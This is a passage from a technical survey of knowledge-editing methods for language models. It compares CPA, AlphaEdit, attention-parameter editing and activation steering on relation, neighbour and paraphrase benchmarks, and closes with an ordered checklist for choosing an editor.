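| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 81.9 | 65.0 | 14.8 | 33.6 |
| RETS | 81.5 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 30.7 | 70.5 |
| ROME with LTI | 82.5 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 32.5 | 52.8 |
| ROME with CPA | 83.5 | 82.0 | 92.2 | 37.3 | 76.2 |

CPA does best on every measure here, though its lead over LTI on CounterFact_RS is only one point with GPT-J. The ablation suggests that both phases are needed. With only the first phase, the neighbour score fell to about 20 to 35 per cent, because nothing tied the new answer to the subject. With an ordinary one-phase search, the relation failures returned.

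These scores can't be compared with SADR's 27.8 per cent because they come from different tests. On GPT-J, plain ROME scores 11.9 per cent on Wang and colleagues' relation test and 52.8 on CounterFact_RS. CounterFact_RS is built from each unedited model's top predictions, so an unedited model always scores 100 per cent. Even within the table, CPA on GPT-J scores 83.5 per cent on one benchmark and 37.3 on the other. On Qwen, RETS does worse than ROME on CounterFact_RS but much better on EVOKE. Liu and colleagues didn't include SADR, so the two methods still need to be tested on the same questions.

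The main table has no paraphrase column, so it misses some of CPA's drawbacks. In a smaller test, deeper anchor layers tended to give better relation scores but worse paraphrase scores. On ZsRE, where the prompts are questions, GPT-J edited with CPA scored 87.1 per cent for edit success and 71.0 for paraphrases, compared with 99.9 and 94.2 for ROME. Adding CPA to AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B raised the relation score from 65.0 to 88.9 per cent but lowered edit success from 100 to 92. Some of CPA's advantage may therefore come from weaker edits, and a trade-off curve like the one for SADR would show how much.

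### Protecting other knowledge with AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit changes the update and leaves the search alone. *AlphaEdit* (2024) starts from the keys $K_0$ of the knowledge to preserve. Before adding an update $\Delta$ to the weights, it multiplies the update by a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. The layer's output for every preserved key then stays the same:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The method builds $P$ from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are close to zero. Existing keys have almost no component along these directions.

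This protects facts about the Louvre from an edit to the Eiffel Tower, but it can't protect other facts about the tower, such as its colour. When a prompt begins with "Eiffel Tower", the lookup key at "Tower" is the same whatever question follows, so the edit changes the layer's output for every question. AlphaEdit's relation scores in the table above fit this reasoning. They are higher than ROME's on GPT-J but lower on Qwen and GPT-2 XL, where AlphaEdit scored 41.2 per cent on GPT-2 XL against ROME's 45.7.

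AlphaEdit also protects other keys imperfectly. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit disturbed preserved knowledge in Llama-3 more as the number of edits grew, and often more than MEMIT did, because the eigenvalues it treats as zero are only close to zero. The projection can also weaken the edit when the edited subject's key lies largely in the directions that existing keys use, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out.

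*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the published edit, paraphrase and neighbour scores. After 2,000 edits to GPT-J, 99.8 per cent of edits succeeded, and the neighbour score fell from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent. On the newer Llama-3.2 1B, it fell from 85.1 to 60.0 per cent. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit is a reasonable choice for long series of edits within those limits, but it doesn't address the failures that a single edit causes for its own subject.

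### Editing attention parameters

If some facts depend on attention parameters, an editor that changes only MLPs may leave part of the old fact in place. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits both. In its causal tracing on Qwen2.5 7B, attention outputs had a strong effect in about the first five layers. Its method, IntAttn-Edit, treats the output matrix $W_O$ of selected attention layers as another memory, whose lookup key is the combined output of the heads. It updates $W_O$ and the second MLP matrix with the same least-squares formula, and sizes the two updates according to their measured effects.

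Liu and colleagues report higher edit success, better generalisation and good preservation of other knowledge. But the tracing that motivates the method calls for caution, because Choe and colleagues' restoring and severing tests gave conflicting results about early attention in Qwen models. Editing $W_O$ also changes only what a head writes. It leaves unchanged the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, so it offers no direct protection against drift.

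A more radical approach would add new attention heads for the edit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) first wrote a new association into one spare MLP neuron of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design. This moved the target word from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss on other text by 0.25%. A rank-one update that only brought the target into the top ten raised that loss forty times as much. Oskin also installed an attention head that marks a chosen token and, two layers later, a neuron that responds to the mark, so that the edit takes effect only where that token occurred earlier in the text.

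If such a condition required the word "located", it could stop a location edit from changing the model's answer about the tower's colour. But the edit would still affect the distraction prompt, which also contains "located", and it would not apply to "Eiffel Tower stands in", which lacks the word. A useful condition would have to recognise the relation regardless of wording.

### Steering activations without changing the weights

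MEGA, the method in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, turns the steering experiment described earlier into an editor. A detector checks whether a prompt falls within the scope of the edit. If it does, MEGA takes the activations where attention outputs enter the residual stream, reduces them to 512 dimensions, and shifts them, across a range of middle and late layers. Otherwise, the model runs as before.

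On CounterFact, MEGA's edits were unusually robust. When a prompt cast doubt on the new fact, GPT-2 XL kept to it in every case, whereas with ROME it did so in 36 per cent of cases on one version of the test and 7 per cent on the other. On Popular, a set of edits about well-known entities, the relation scores were no better overall:

| Model | ROME | MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 32% |
| Llama-2 7B | 53% | 33% |

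With only 120 edits, the five-point difference for GPT-2 XL could be due to chance, but MEGA's deficit on Llama-2 probably isn't. So a method can leave every weight unchanged and still answer the wrong question with the new object. If the detector lets through other questions about the subject, the steering pushes their answers towards the new object as well.

### An order of checks for choosing an editor

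The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Run every test on the unedited model as well.
2. Measure perplexity after each edit and set aside any collapsed models.
3. Check that the edit works in generated text and on paraphrases, and record the new object's probability as well as the pass rate. Include questions if users will ask questions.
4. Run the relation test and the distraction test separately. A good neighbour score can't replace either, and the repairs above often help one much more than the other.
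5. Weaken the competing editor until its paraphrase probability matches, then compare the side effects. An advantage that disappears at equal strength isn't worth paying for.
6. Compare editors only on the same model and the same questions, and express each gain as a share of the damage restored.
7. If the claim is that an editor works by reducing attention drift, measure the signed change in the subject's weight on the failing prompts. Then test whether restoring the original attention weights removes the errors that remain.
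8. Repeat the tests at the number of edits planned and on the model that will be used. AlphaEdit's decline after about 5,000 edits and RETS's poor neighbour score on Qwen (42.7 per cent) would both have escaped a test of single edits on GPT-2 XL.
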